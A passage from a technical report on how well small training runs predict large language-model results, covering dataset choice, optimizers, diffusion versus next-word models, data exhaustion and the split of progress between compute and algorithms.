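The Evolved Transformer's lead in loss disappeared at the second-smallest size, which takes about three times as much computation per pass as the smallest. On SuperGLUE, its lead lasted one size longer. Of the ten designs, the standard transformer improved fastest with scale, although it was not the best at every size. All ten designs used the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule, which may have suited some better than others. Later studies tried to fix this weakness.

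### Choosing a dataset

Measuring how often small runs mislead developers requires large runs of the losing candidates too, which developers rarely do. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, included those runs. The team prepared 25 training datasets and trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, using three random starting points for each combination. Training the 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H100s.

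Magnusson and colleagues then averaged each model's scores on ten multiple-choice tests. For each of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 datasets, they checked whether the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better model at 1 billion parameters. With small models of 150 million parameters, this was true for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The published model sizes and token counts imply that these small runs used about a fiftieth as much compute as the large ones.

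An 80% success rate still means wrong predictions for about 60 of the 300 pairs. Some of those pairs were probably near-ties, since scores varied between otherwise identical large runs, with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. But the 80% also includes easy comparisons between very different datasets. A developer who has already discarded the bad datasets and is choosing between two strengths of the same quality filter should expect a lower success rate.

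Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves across several model sizes. For the same compute, none chose datasets better than simply comparing them at one small size, even though only curve fitting can predict that one dataset will overtake another at larger sizes. The standard fit's predictions of the large models' scores were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, enough to put two similar datasets in the wrong order. One of the more complicated fits was off by 65 points. The datasets' curves seemed to cross often, but the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

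### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

The 80% is an average over tests with very different results. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models ranked the datasets well with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the ranking was hardly better than guessing until the models were close to the target in compute.

A small model can improve without getting more answers right, so Magnusson and colleagues also measured the probability it gave to the correct answer. This made several tests more than 80% predictable using 0.01% of the target compute, including MMLU and two programming tests on which small models' usual scores had been useless. It did not help with two mathematics tests.

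Predicting a candidate's score is harder than predicting which candidate will score higher. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tests from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly enough to extrapolate on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

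Even the choice of text for measuring loss can mislead. Models trained on different datasets need to be compared on the same text, and Lourie and colleagues tried both ordinary web pages and computer code. On a test of answering questions in conversation, which of two training datasets seemed to give better scores for the same loss depended on which text they used. They also compared two studies that shared ten tests and found that CommonsenseQA scores rose steadily in one study but not in the other, which had used fewer answer choices.

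Models with different network designs can also have the same loss but different abilities. In experiments by Tay and colleagues, the largest Funnel Transformer, a design that shortens the text as it processes it, and the "large" standard transformer both had a loss of 1.61. The Funnel Transformer scored 68.0 on the SuperGLUE test, while the standard transformer scored 78.3. A developer who forecast the loss correctly could therefore still have misjudged the SuperGLUE score by about ten points.

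### Choosing an optimizer

An *optimizer* is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, but many papers have introduced rivals that they claim train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* by comparing eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They used one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of training data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

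The researchers tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that helped. Differences in tuning alone explained many of the earlier claims. Several papers had compared their new optimizer with AdamW using settings from an old GPT-3 recipe. Choosing a better learning rate made AdamW twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model.

The best new optimizers, such as Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust them together, whereas AdamW adjusts each one separately. They were at most 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on the smallest models and about 1.1 times as fast on the largest, where the speedup no longer improved test results. With the most data, the 1.2-billion-parameter models averaged 67.2% on these tests with AdamW and 67.0% with Muon.

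Wen and colleagues fitted a two-variable scaling law to the losses of each optimizer and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Putting that size and 140 billion tokens into their formulas gives

AdamW: loss = 2.571

Muon: loss = 2.573

The curves cross at about 5 billion parameters, but the predicted gap at 7 billion is only 0.002. The formulas' typical error is larger than that even on the runs they were fitted to (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon), so they can't reliably predict whether the ranking would reverse.

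The study also observed reversals directly, without extrapolation. Muon led with up to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but SOAP and another optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times or more. Rankings could also change during training because some optimizers gain more than others as the learning rate falls toward the end, so comparing half-finished runs can identify the wrong winner.

Three months later, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) disputed that the advantage shrinks. The researchers tuned the optimizers on a model with 190 million parameters and used mathematical rules to adjust two settings, the learning rate and weight decay, for larger models. With the right rules, Muon, SOAP and a third optimizer, Shampoo, kept a speedup of about 1.4 times on models with up to 1.4 billion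 parameters. The speedup quickly disappeared when the researchers left the settings unchanged. Rules that work well for AdamW cut Muon's speedup to less than 1.1 times on the largest model.

A small tuning error, such as a slightly wrong learning rate, can hide a method's whole advantage because loss falls so slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute.

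Wen and colleagues fitted formulas to predict the best settings for their largest models. In a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found, but they ran that search only for AdamW. If the formulas were less accurate for Muon, they would have underestimated Muon's speedup. The two studies also used different batch sizes and amounts of data, so tuning may not explain all of the disagreement.

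Work from 2026 suggests that Muon's advantage over AdamW lasts, at least as training data grows. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) finds that AdamW needs 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon across most of the range tested. A newer optimizer, ADANA, starts behind Muon but improves faster with longer training and catches up. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) criticizes the common practice of fitting loss to compute alone, because it merges model size and data into one number. Wen and colleagues found that the speedup grew with more data and shrank with larger models, and a forecaster who fits a single curve to compute could easily miss both effects.

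Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, using a variant of Muon, so the method works at that size. Nobody has published a matching run with AdamW, so it's unclear whether AdamW would have done worse.

### How much tuning a small run needs

Tuning may also explain why many researchers distrust very small experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 randomly chosen combinations of settings at each size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256.

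Small models need more attempts because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts therefore have about a 28% chance of finding a good combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The extra attempts add relatively little compute, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

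The researchers then applied the method to a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Transformers contain layers that rescale the numbers passing through the network, and designers had disagreed about whether to put these layers before or after each main step. Experiments on models with 4 and 34 million parameters, checked at 134 million, favored putting them before, which is now standard practice. The researchers knew the answer in advance, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction about an open question.

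Long extrapolations from these curves are also risky, because the predicted winner can depend on what is assumed about the floor on the loss. When the researchers let each design have its own floor, the "after" design eventually won at scales far beyond the data, but when they assumed a shared floor, the "before" design stayed ahead. Repeated small experiments gave widely different estimates of the floor, because no small model gets near it. The predicted reversal between AdamW and Muon has the same weakness, since it relies on separately fitted floors of 1.73 for AdamW and 1.81 for Muon.

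### Finding slow starters in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers usually measure the share of problems a model solves, which can't exceed 100% and often levels off much earlier. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to this share:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R0 is the share solved before this training, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula therefore has separate parameters for how fast a method improves and for its ceiling.

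An invented example shows how this can identify a late winner. Suppose that two methods start at 30% and have B = 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 55% and makes half its gain in 2,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics chip). The slow one has a ceiling of 61% and needs 5,000:

| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 42.5% | 38.9% |
| 8,000 | 50.0% | 49.1% |
| 16,000 | 52.2% | 53.6% |
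| 100,000 | 54.5% | 59.5% |

The slower method overtakes the faster one at 10,500 GPU-hours. The faster one is still ahead at 8,000, but a good fit to the data up to that point would show that its performance ceiling is lower.

Khatri and colleagues found several changes that slowed a model's early progress but raised its final score, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics problems. Letting the model write longer solutions had this effect, and so did using larger batches of problems. The researchers describe this as an instance of Sutton's bitter lesson, and their version of it gives developers a way to identify the eventual winner before it takes the lead.

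The ScaleRL recipe combines the best choices. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a ScaleRL run closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours successfully predicted performance up to 45,000. These are real predictions of later performance, but they extend compute by factors of only two and about three.

The method has limits even over that range. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, or two percentage points, so the curves can't reliably distinguish methods whose ceilings differ by less. The forecasts also worked only for stable recipes. Some of the choices tested became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, which can't be predicted from a smooth early curve. Finally, the ceiling depends on the model and the set of problems as well as the method. The larger model passed the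 smaller one's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

### What judgment achieves without small runs

Small runs are worth doing only if they predict better than experienced researchers can guess. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested such guesses. Given a research goal and two competing ideas, human experts and language models had to predict which idea had scored better on a set of benchmarks. On questions about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A language model trained on past results, with a tool for looking up papers, was right 64.4% of the time on the same questions and 77% on a broader set. Without this training, leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, also did no better than chance.

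The trained system was right on about 64% of unpublished ideas, which could not have been in its training data. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later found that specially trained small models could match or beat leading general models at a similar task. The paper did not test whether these models help researchers choose what to work on.

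These figures aren't directly comparable with the 80% in DataDecide, because the ideas differed more in kind than the datasets did. But if experts guess at chance level, even an imperfect small run adds a lot of information. The trained models learned from published results, mostly at whatever scale the original researchers could afford. They may be good at predicting which method wins a small experiment but not at predicting whether it will also win a large one.

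### How far ahead the rankings hold

The distance between the small runs and their targets can be converted into years. Training compute for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a fiftyfold gap corresponds to about 2.4 years of growth:

| Test | Extra compute at the target | Years of frontier growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets, Magnusson and colleagues | 50× | 2.4 | 80% of pairs right |
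| Optimizers, Wen and colleagues | 85× | 2.8 | Muon still ahead of AdamW, by much less |
| Optimizers, Qiu and colleagues | 54× | 2.5 | Muon's speedup unchanged |
| Position of rescaling layers, *Small-Scale Experiments* | 16× | 1.7 | Standard design correctly favored |
| Reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues | 2× to 3× | 0.4 to 0.6 | Later scores close to the curve |

These tests support using small pretraining runs to rank methods at roughly 15 to 100 times the compute, with some mistakes. DataDecide extended this range to 10,000 times or more on individual benchmarks, but only with a favorable test or measure. For reinforcement learning, the evidence covers a factor of about three. All of these gaps are far smaller than the millionfold extrapolation in the crossover example.

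The runs in these comparisons were also small in absolute terms. The largest pretraining runs used about 10^21 FLOP, around 100,000 times less than a run of 10^26 FLOP. Laboratories can run larger tests privately, but the compute required rises quickly. If each small run uses a fiftieth of the final run's compute, comparing 25 candidates takes half as much compute as the final run.

These studies also compared closely related options: two collections of text, two optimizers, or two versions of the same reinforcement-learning recipe. Different kinds of training, such as ordinary next-word prediction and diffusion language modeling, are harder to compare this way because their losses may not be comparable.

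## Which training methods gain when compute grows faster than text

Small runs predict large ones best when both have plenty of fresh text. Frontier developers may soon run short of it, because training compute grows several times a year while people write new text at a fairly steady rate. If both trends continue, developers will have far more compute for each page of text. Methods that learn more from a page but need more compute should then overtake methods that learn quickly. Some researchers have used this forecast to predict that the winner will be *diffusion language models*, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one.

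### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, predicted that language models would use up all high-quality text by 2024. When Villalobos and colleagues revised the forecast in 2024, they moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. They estimated the stock in tokens, which for current models are words or pieces of words:

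1. Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each.
2. A token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the median is 510 trillion.
3. Only 10 to 40% of this text is good enough to train on.
4. A model can usefully read the same text several times, which they count as up to a fivefold increase.

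The result is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. That figure includes repeats, so about 130 trillion (a quarter of 510 trillion) is a better guide to the number of unique tokens.

The 2022 forecast failed because it defined usable text too narrowly. It assumed that about half of good text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than those sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. Accounting for training on the same text more than once raised it another two to five times. Moore had underestimated the supply of transcribed speech in a similar way.

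Under the Chinchilla rule, data grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fourfold a year, data has to double. Going from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 300 trillion takes a 20-fold increase, or 4.3 doublings:

| Growth of compute per year | Stock of text, in tokens | Years of growth from 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 100 trillion | 2.7 |
| 4× | 130 trillion, without repeats | 3.1 |
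| 4× | 300 trillion | 4.3 |
| 5× | 300 trillion | 3.7 |
| 4× | 1,000 trillion | 6.1 |

A threefold error in the estimated stock of text moves the date by less than two years. In October 2026, *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, still cited the range of 2026 to 2032.

Some frontier models may be further from the limit than this trend suggests. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and a training run of that size needs only about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. At about 200 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Llama 3, the same run needs 58 trillion.

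The ratio of compute to text is easier to forecast than the date when text will run out. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts annual growth at fourfold for pretraining compute and 3% for web text. At those rates, compute per token of text grows almost 900-fold in five years. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that compute will not be the bottleneck in the long run. Developers could use the extra compute to train larger models, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that with a fixed stock of text, the total gain is limited to about what a hundredfold increase in compute would give with enough text to match.

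### Reading the same text again

The cheapest response is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that this helps, with diminishing returns. Their formula converts E passes over a text into an equivalent number of passes over fresh text:

value of E passes = 1 + R · (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))

R sets how slowly repeated text loses its value. With R estimated at about 15, four passes over a dataset are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much new text, and 16 passes are worth one pass over 10.5 times as much. More passes can't raise this above 16 times as much.

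The formula can't describe what happens when repetition does harm. A model that reads a small text too often starts to *overfit*, which means that it memorizes details that don't carry over to other text, and its loss on unseen text rises. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, therefore compared repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text. In about a quarter of the comparisons they could make, the model ended up worse than after a single pass. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after

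passes ≈ 2.7 · (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

This comes to about 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 9.6 at 200. The models in this experiment were small, with at most 361 million parameters.

The best number of passes over the same text also falls as models get larger. With a billion different tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Plain repetition can therefore sustain growth for a few years at most. Chai and Xiong also found that going through one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next gave a much higher loss than spreading the repeats out.

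### Training as if compute were free

Kim and colleagues asked which training method would be best if compute were unlimited but text were limited. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens. With the usual recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes over the text for each model.

The remedy was much stronger *weight decay*, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step and so makes memorizing harder. Developers usually set it to 0.1, often because earlier recipes did. The best value for the two larger models was 3.2. With each size tuned separately, loss fell steadily as models grew:

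loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

N is the number of parameters in billions, so 3.43 is the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

They then trained several models with 300 million parameters on the same text, each from a different random start, and averaged their predictions. Three models were enough to do better than the predicted limit for a single model. With an unlimited number of models, the predicted loss was 3.34, or 3.27 if each model trained for longer with less weight decay. Those settings were not the best for a single model, so a developer who tuned one model and then built the group would have picked the wrong ones.

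Kim and colleagues estimate that using larger groups of larger models achieves the same loss as the usual recipe with 5.17 times less text. If the need for data doubles every year, that delays the shortage by about 2.4 years. Users would not have to run the whole group, because a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit.

The ranking depends on estimated limits that no model has reached. Repeating the experiments changed these estimates by at most 0.02, which is less than the gap between the two methods. But Llama 3 was trained on 75,000 times as much text as the models in these experiments, and only an extrapolation supports the claim that the saving persists with larger datasets.

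### How diffusion models get more from a text

A next-word model learns from a sentence in one order, left to right. Diffusion training hides a random share of the words and has the model predict them from the remaining words on both sides, hiding different words on each pass. A ten-word sentence offers ten next-word predictions but 1,024 patterns of hidden and visible words, so repeated passes over the same sentence keep giving the model new exercises. To generate text, the diffusion model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several rounds, often several words at a time.

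This variety takes more compute, because the model learns only from the hidden words in each pass and must learn many kinds of prediction instead of one. Earlier work had found that diffusion models needed about 16 times as much compute as next-word models to reach the same loss. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that those comparisons used each text only once, so they could not show whether diffusion needed more compute or more text.

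The researchers trained 100 next-word models and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 passes. After one pass over 100 million tokens, diffusion had a loss of 10.65, far worse than the 7.07 for next-word models. The best next-word model reached 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. When the researchers fitted the repetition formula to these runs, R, which sets how slowly repeated text loses its value, was about 30 for next-word models and 500 for diffusion. A hundred passes over the same text were therefore worth about 30 passes of fresh text for next-word models and about 90 for diffusion.

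Prabhudesai and colleagues also estimated the crossover point for a given number of different tokens, U:

crossover compute ∝ U^2.174

Ten times as much text raises the compute needed to reach the crossover about 150 times. A developer who follows the Chinchilla rule uses only 100 times as much compute for ten times the text, and so gets further from the crossover. The full formula puts the crossover at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP for 100 million tokens and about 8 × 10^30 FLOP for Llama 3's 15 trillion. The second figure is 17,000 times the compute of the largest known training run, a gap that would take six years to close at the current rate of growth. Extending a formula from 100 million tokens to 15 trillion is very risky, but taken at face value, it did not favor diffusion for general frontier models in 2026.

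*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier crossover. Two models with 1.7 billion parameters were trained on 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code, for about 150 passes. The diffusion model overtook the next-word model early in training on one pair of programming tests and near the end on another. Each run took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while the formula puts the crossover at about 10^24. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the paper compares test scores at a fixed model size and the formula compares the lowest loss at any size. Still, the gap of about 70 times equals more than two years of compute growth.

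In another experiment by Ni and colleagues, diffusion models did about as well with 0.5 billion different tokens as next-word models did with 1.5 billion. A diffusion model trained for 480 passes over a billion tokens scored 56% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, while the next-word model scored 41%. But they estimate that diffusion needs over 100 times as much training compute to reach its best performance. They forecast that where text is the limit, the diffusion language model "is the final winner".

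### A retuned rival

That forecast assumed that the next-word models in these comparisons were about as good as such models get, and two later studies dispute this. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with Kim's stronger weight decay, using 257 million parameters and 100 million different tokens. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tried both weight decay and *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They used 600 million parameters and 3 billion tokens:

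| Method | Loss, Xu and colleagues (lower is better) | Average test score, Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word, usual settings | 3.88 | 46.8% |
| Diffusion, usual settings | 3.60 | 48.1% |
| Next-word, stronger weight decay | 3.42 | 50.0% |
| Next-word, dropout | not tested | 51.3% |
| Diffusion, stronger weight decay | 3.48 | not tested |

Retuning both methods erased the lead that diffusion had with the usual settings. Xu and colleagues call them comparable, because the loss reported for diffusion is only an upper bound on its true loss. As with the new optimizers, much of the apparent advantage came from poor tuning of the older method.

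The question isn't fully settled. Ni and colleagues also tried dropout, but it did not close the gap with diffusion. Their models had one token of text per parameter and Gao's had five, so diffusion may keep an advantage where text is extremely scarce. Gao and colleagues also stopped after 120 passes through the text, when a diffusion model may still improve a lot with more training.

Developers can also combine the two methods. Xu and colleagues added practice on partly hidden text to an ordinary next-word model that already had strong weight decay. They estimate that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) trained single models on both tasks and looked for the best mixture. The best share of next-word prediction was 98.4% with one pass over the text, 75% with 32 passes and 12.5% with 128. The ranking therefore shifts in the predicted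 direction as text becomes scarce, but gradually.

Meanwhile, diffusion has come to need less compute when text is plentiful. For *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models on fresh text with up to 10^20 FLOP each. By the old measure, diffusion needed 17.8 times the compute of a next-word model. Scoring it in the order it writes reduced this to 12.8 times. Newer designs write short blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within each block. They needed 7.8 times the compute with blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 times with blocks of four.

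Part of that saving comes from making diffusion more like next-word prediction, since the two are identical when a block is one token long. The more efficient designs are also unlikely to overtake next-word models on fresh text. Their fitted exponents are close, at 0.062 to 0.066 for diffusion and 0.062 for next-word models. The crossover formula gives about 2 × 10^30 FLOP for the earliest crossover, but this figure is very uncertain because the curves are nearly parallel.

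### What developers chose

A forecaster who expected a shortage of text to make diffusion models spread would have been partly right. Several large ones appeared in 2026, including Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, but mainly because they generate text faster, not because text was scarce. Wang and colleagues cite openly available diffusion models that are about 2.5 times as fast as next-word models of similar accuracy, and commercial ones with reported speedups of up to ten times.

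The leading developers publish little about their training data, so the evidence on their other choices is mostly indirect. One is *synthetic data*, text that a model has written. Ni and colleagues note that developers were already getting good results by having models rewrite existing texts in several versions. These rewrites give a next-word model some of the variety that diffusion gets from hiding words. Moonshot used them to train Kimi K2.

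Developers can also put more of their compute into *post-training*, the stages after pretraining, which include reinforcement learning. A model that practices on problems with checkable answers produces its own training material, so a developer can use more compute without a matching amount of new human writing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI expanded post-training on a smaller model for GPT-5 because it was under heavy time pressure from competitors. If so, the immediate reason was time pressure rather than a shortage of text.

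Developers also buy new data from people. A November 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (虎嗅网, 2026), says that developers have largely used up the good public text and that a single record of a complex work task can sell for about 10,000 yuan. It also reports serious quality problems in this market, where subcontractors pad large orders with poor material. In response, buyers train models with and without each supplier's data and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help.

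Villalobos and colleagues considered paying people to write text, but rejected the idea for general pretraining. They calculated that ten million people writing full-time would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers instead pay experts for small amounts of work, which that calculation doesn't cover.

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues named three likely responses to a shortage of text: synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data such as images, and methods that need less data. They considered synthetic data one of the most promising and noted that it worked best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. This anticipated the later emphasis on such tasks quite well, although they listed learning from interaction separately and wrote little about it. But they also said they could not predict which innovations would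 succeed, and a list this broad would have been hard to prove wrong.

They were less successful in predicting that better selection of training text would bring only modest gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public datasets and training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 in small runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer datasets reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The newer datasets also drew on more of the web, so better selection doesn't account for all of the reduction from data.

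## How much of language-model progress came from compute, 2012 to 2026

Language models improved because developers used more compute and learned to get more from each operation. How much credit the compute-scaling view deserves depends on how researchers divide the gains between these two causes. Published estimates of this split differ widely, partly because scale-dependent improvements, which save more compute in larger runs, don't belong wholly to either cause.

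### Dividing the gains

Researchers usually express each improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. An improvement with a gain of 3 cuts that compute to a third. Effective compute, the quantity Cotra projected, is actual compute multiplied by all these gains. Because the factors multiply, researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale.

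Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2024, using data on hundreds of language models. According to the summary in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while compute grew by seven orders of magnitude. Since 22,000 is 4.3 orders of magnitude, algorithms supplied about 38% of the combined gain, measured in orders of magnitude, and compute about 62%. On average, efficiency grew by a factor of 2.5 each year.

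That estimate has the same weakness as the straight-line fits for chess and Go. Newer models also tend to be larger, so it's hard to tell whether a 2023 model is better because of its recipe or its size. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that correcting for this could lower the 22,000 by about a factor of ten. Algorithms would then account for 32%.

On either figure, compute contributed more than algorithms, which fits the compute-scaling view. But the figures don't help a forecaster pick a method, because they average the transformer, every new optimizer and every failed rival into one rate.

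### A gain that grows with compute

The calculation also assumes that an improvement is worth the same at every scale. A small example shows what happens if it isn't. Suppose that researchers replace an old method with a new one whose error falls slightly faster:

old method: error = C^(−0.05)

new method: error = C^(−0.06)

At C = 1 the two are equally good. To match a run of the new method with compute C, the old method needs C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore C^0.2. If budgets grow fivefold a year and nobody discovers anything else, the gain develops like this:

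| Years after the discovery | Compute of the new method's run | Compute the old method would need | Gain over the old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1× |
| 5 | 3,125 | 15,625 | 5× |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 244 million | 25× |

Researchers made only one discovery, at the start of the decade, yet algorithmic efficiency rises by 38% a year throughout when measured against the old method and doesn't rise at all when measured against the new one.

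The division of credit is just as arbitrary, because the 25-fold gain depended on both compute and the new method. On the logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 83% of the progress after ten years and the new method for 17%. But the switch would have gained nothing if budgets had stayed at 1, so one could credit compute with everything. Without the discovery, though, the same budgets would have produced less progress.

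The size of this distortion depends on the baseline. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which would keep the distortion small. In the example, a company that compared each year's recipe with the previous year's at the same compute would correctly record no progress after the first switch. The distortion can be larger in historical studies that compare 2023 models with 2012 models.

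### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues, including Neil Thompson of the chess and Go study, tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They began with *ablations*, removing one component at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions (the simple formulas that each unit applies to its input), position codes, rescaling layers, learning-rate schedules and optimizers.

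Most of these changes gave less than a twofold gain, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules hardly mattered. The gains also overlapped. The separate estimates, including the one for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, multiply to a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. For improvements they couldn't easily test, the researchers used published estimates: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 1.68 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and at most 3 for better data. They could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small runs, leaving a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

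Researchers suspected that some improvements become more valuable with scale, so they trained three kinds of model at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. These were a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with four of its parts changed back to early designs, and an LSTM. The modern and retro transformers improved at almost the same rate as they got larger, so the newer designs helped about as much at small sizes as at large ones.

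The LSTM improved more slowly as compute grew. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a gap of about 77 times. Ho and Besiroglu's team had used a very different method to estimate the gain from the same transition and got 60 times, which is reassuringly close.

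The other scale-dependent change was the correction of Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The old and new rules nearly agree at the small scales where Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments, but they diverge as compute grows. With a thousand times more compute than at the point of agreement, the old rule calls for a model about five times too large and about a fifth of the text it should have. Fixing such a mistake has almost no benefit in a small run, but the benefit grows with scale even if the network's design stays the same.

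Gundlach and colleagues then put the pieces together for the compute levels of 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, trained by the old rule | 352× | 72% |
| Old rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct. The total is still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000, perhaps because they left out data and tokenization, whose published estimates they considered too uncertain. In Patel and Han's small runs, newer datasets alone gave a 12-fold gain, which suggests that data could explain much of the gap.

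The extrapolation is very long. At 20 tokens per parameter, training the largest transformer in these experiments would take about 10^17 FLOP, and GPT-3 used three million times as much. The comparison also uses a plain, single-layer LSTM, which was the better choice at these sizes. Researchers have since designed recurrent networks that scale better, but the team did not include them. No one knows how many developers followed the old rule for model size.

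If the result holds, it is the best evidence so far that growing compute can determine which method wins. Gundlach and colleagues point out that compute budgets for notable models grew very steadily, by a factor of 4.1 a year, and that this growth may partly explain why algorithms appeared to improve steadily. A laboratory whose budget had stayed small would have gained far less from the same inventions.

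The difference in slope is also useful for forecasting because it was visible in models with under 30 million parameters. A forecaster who ran this comparison in 2017 could have chosen the transformer and expected its lead to grow, although Gundlach and colleagues ran it in 2025, when the transformer was already known to have won. Most of the other changes they tested improved at the same rate as what they replaced, so more compute did not favor either version.

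### Efficiency measured by what models can do

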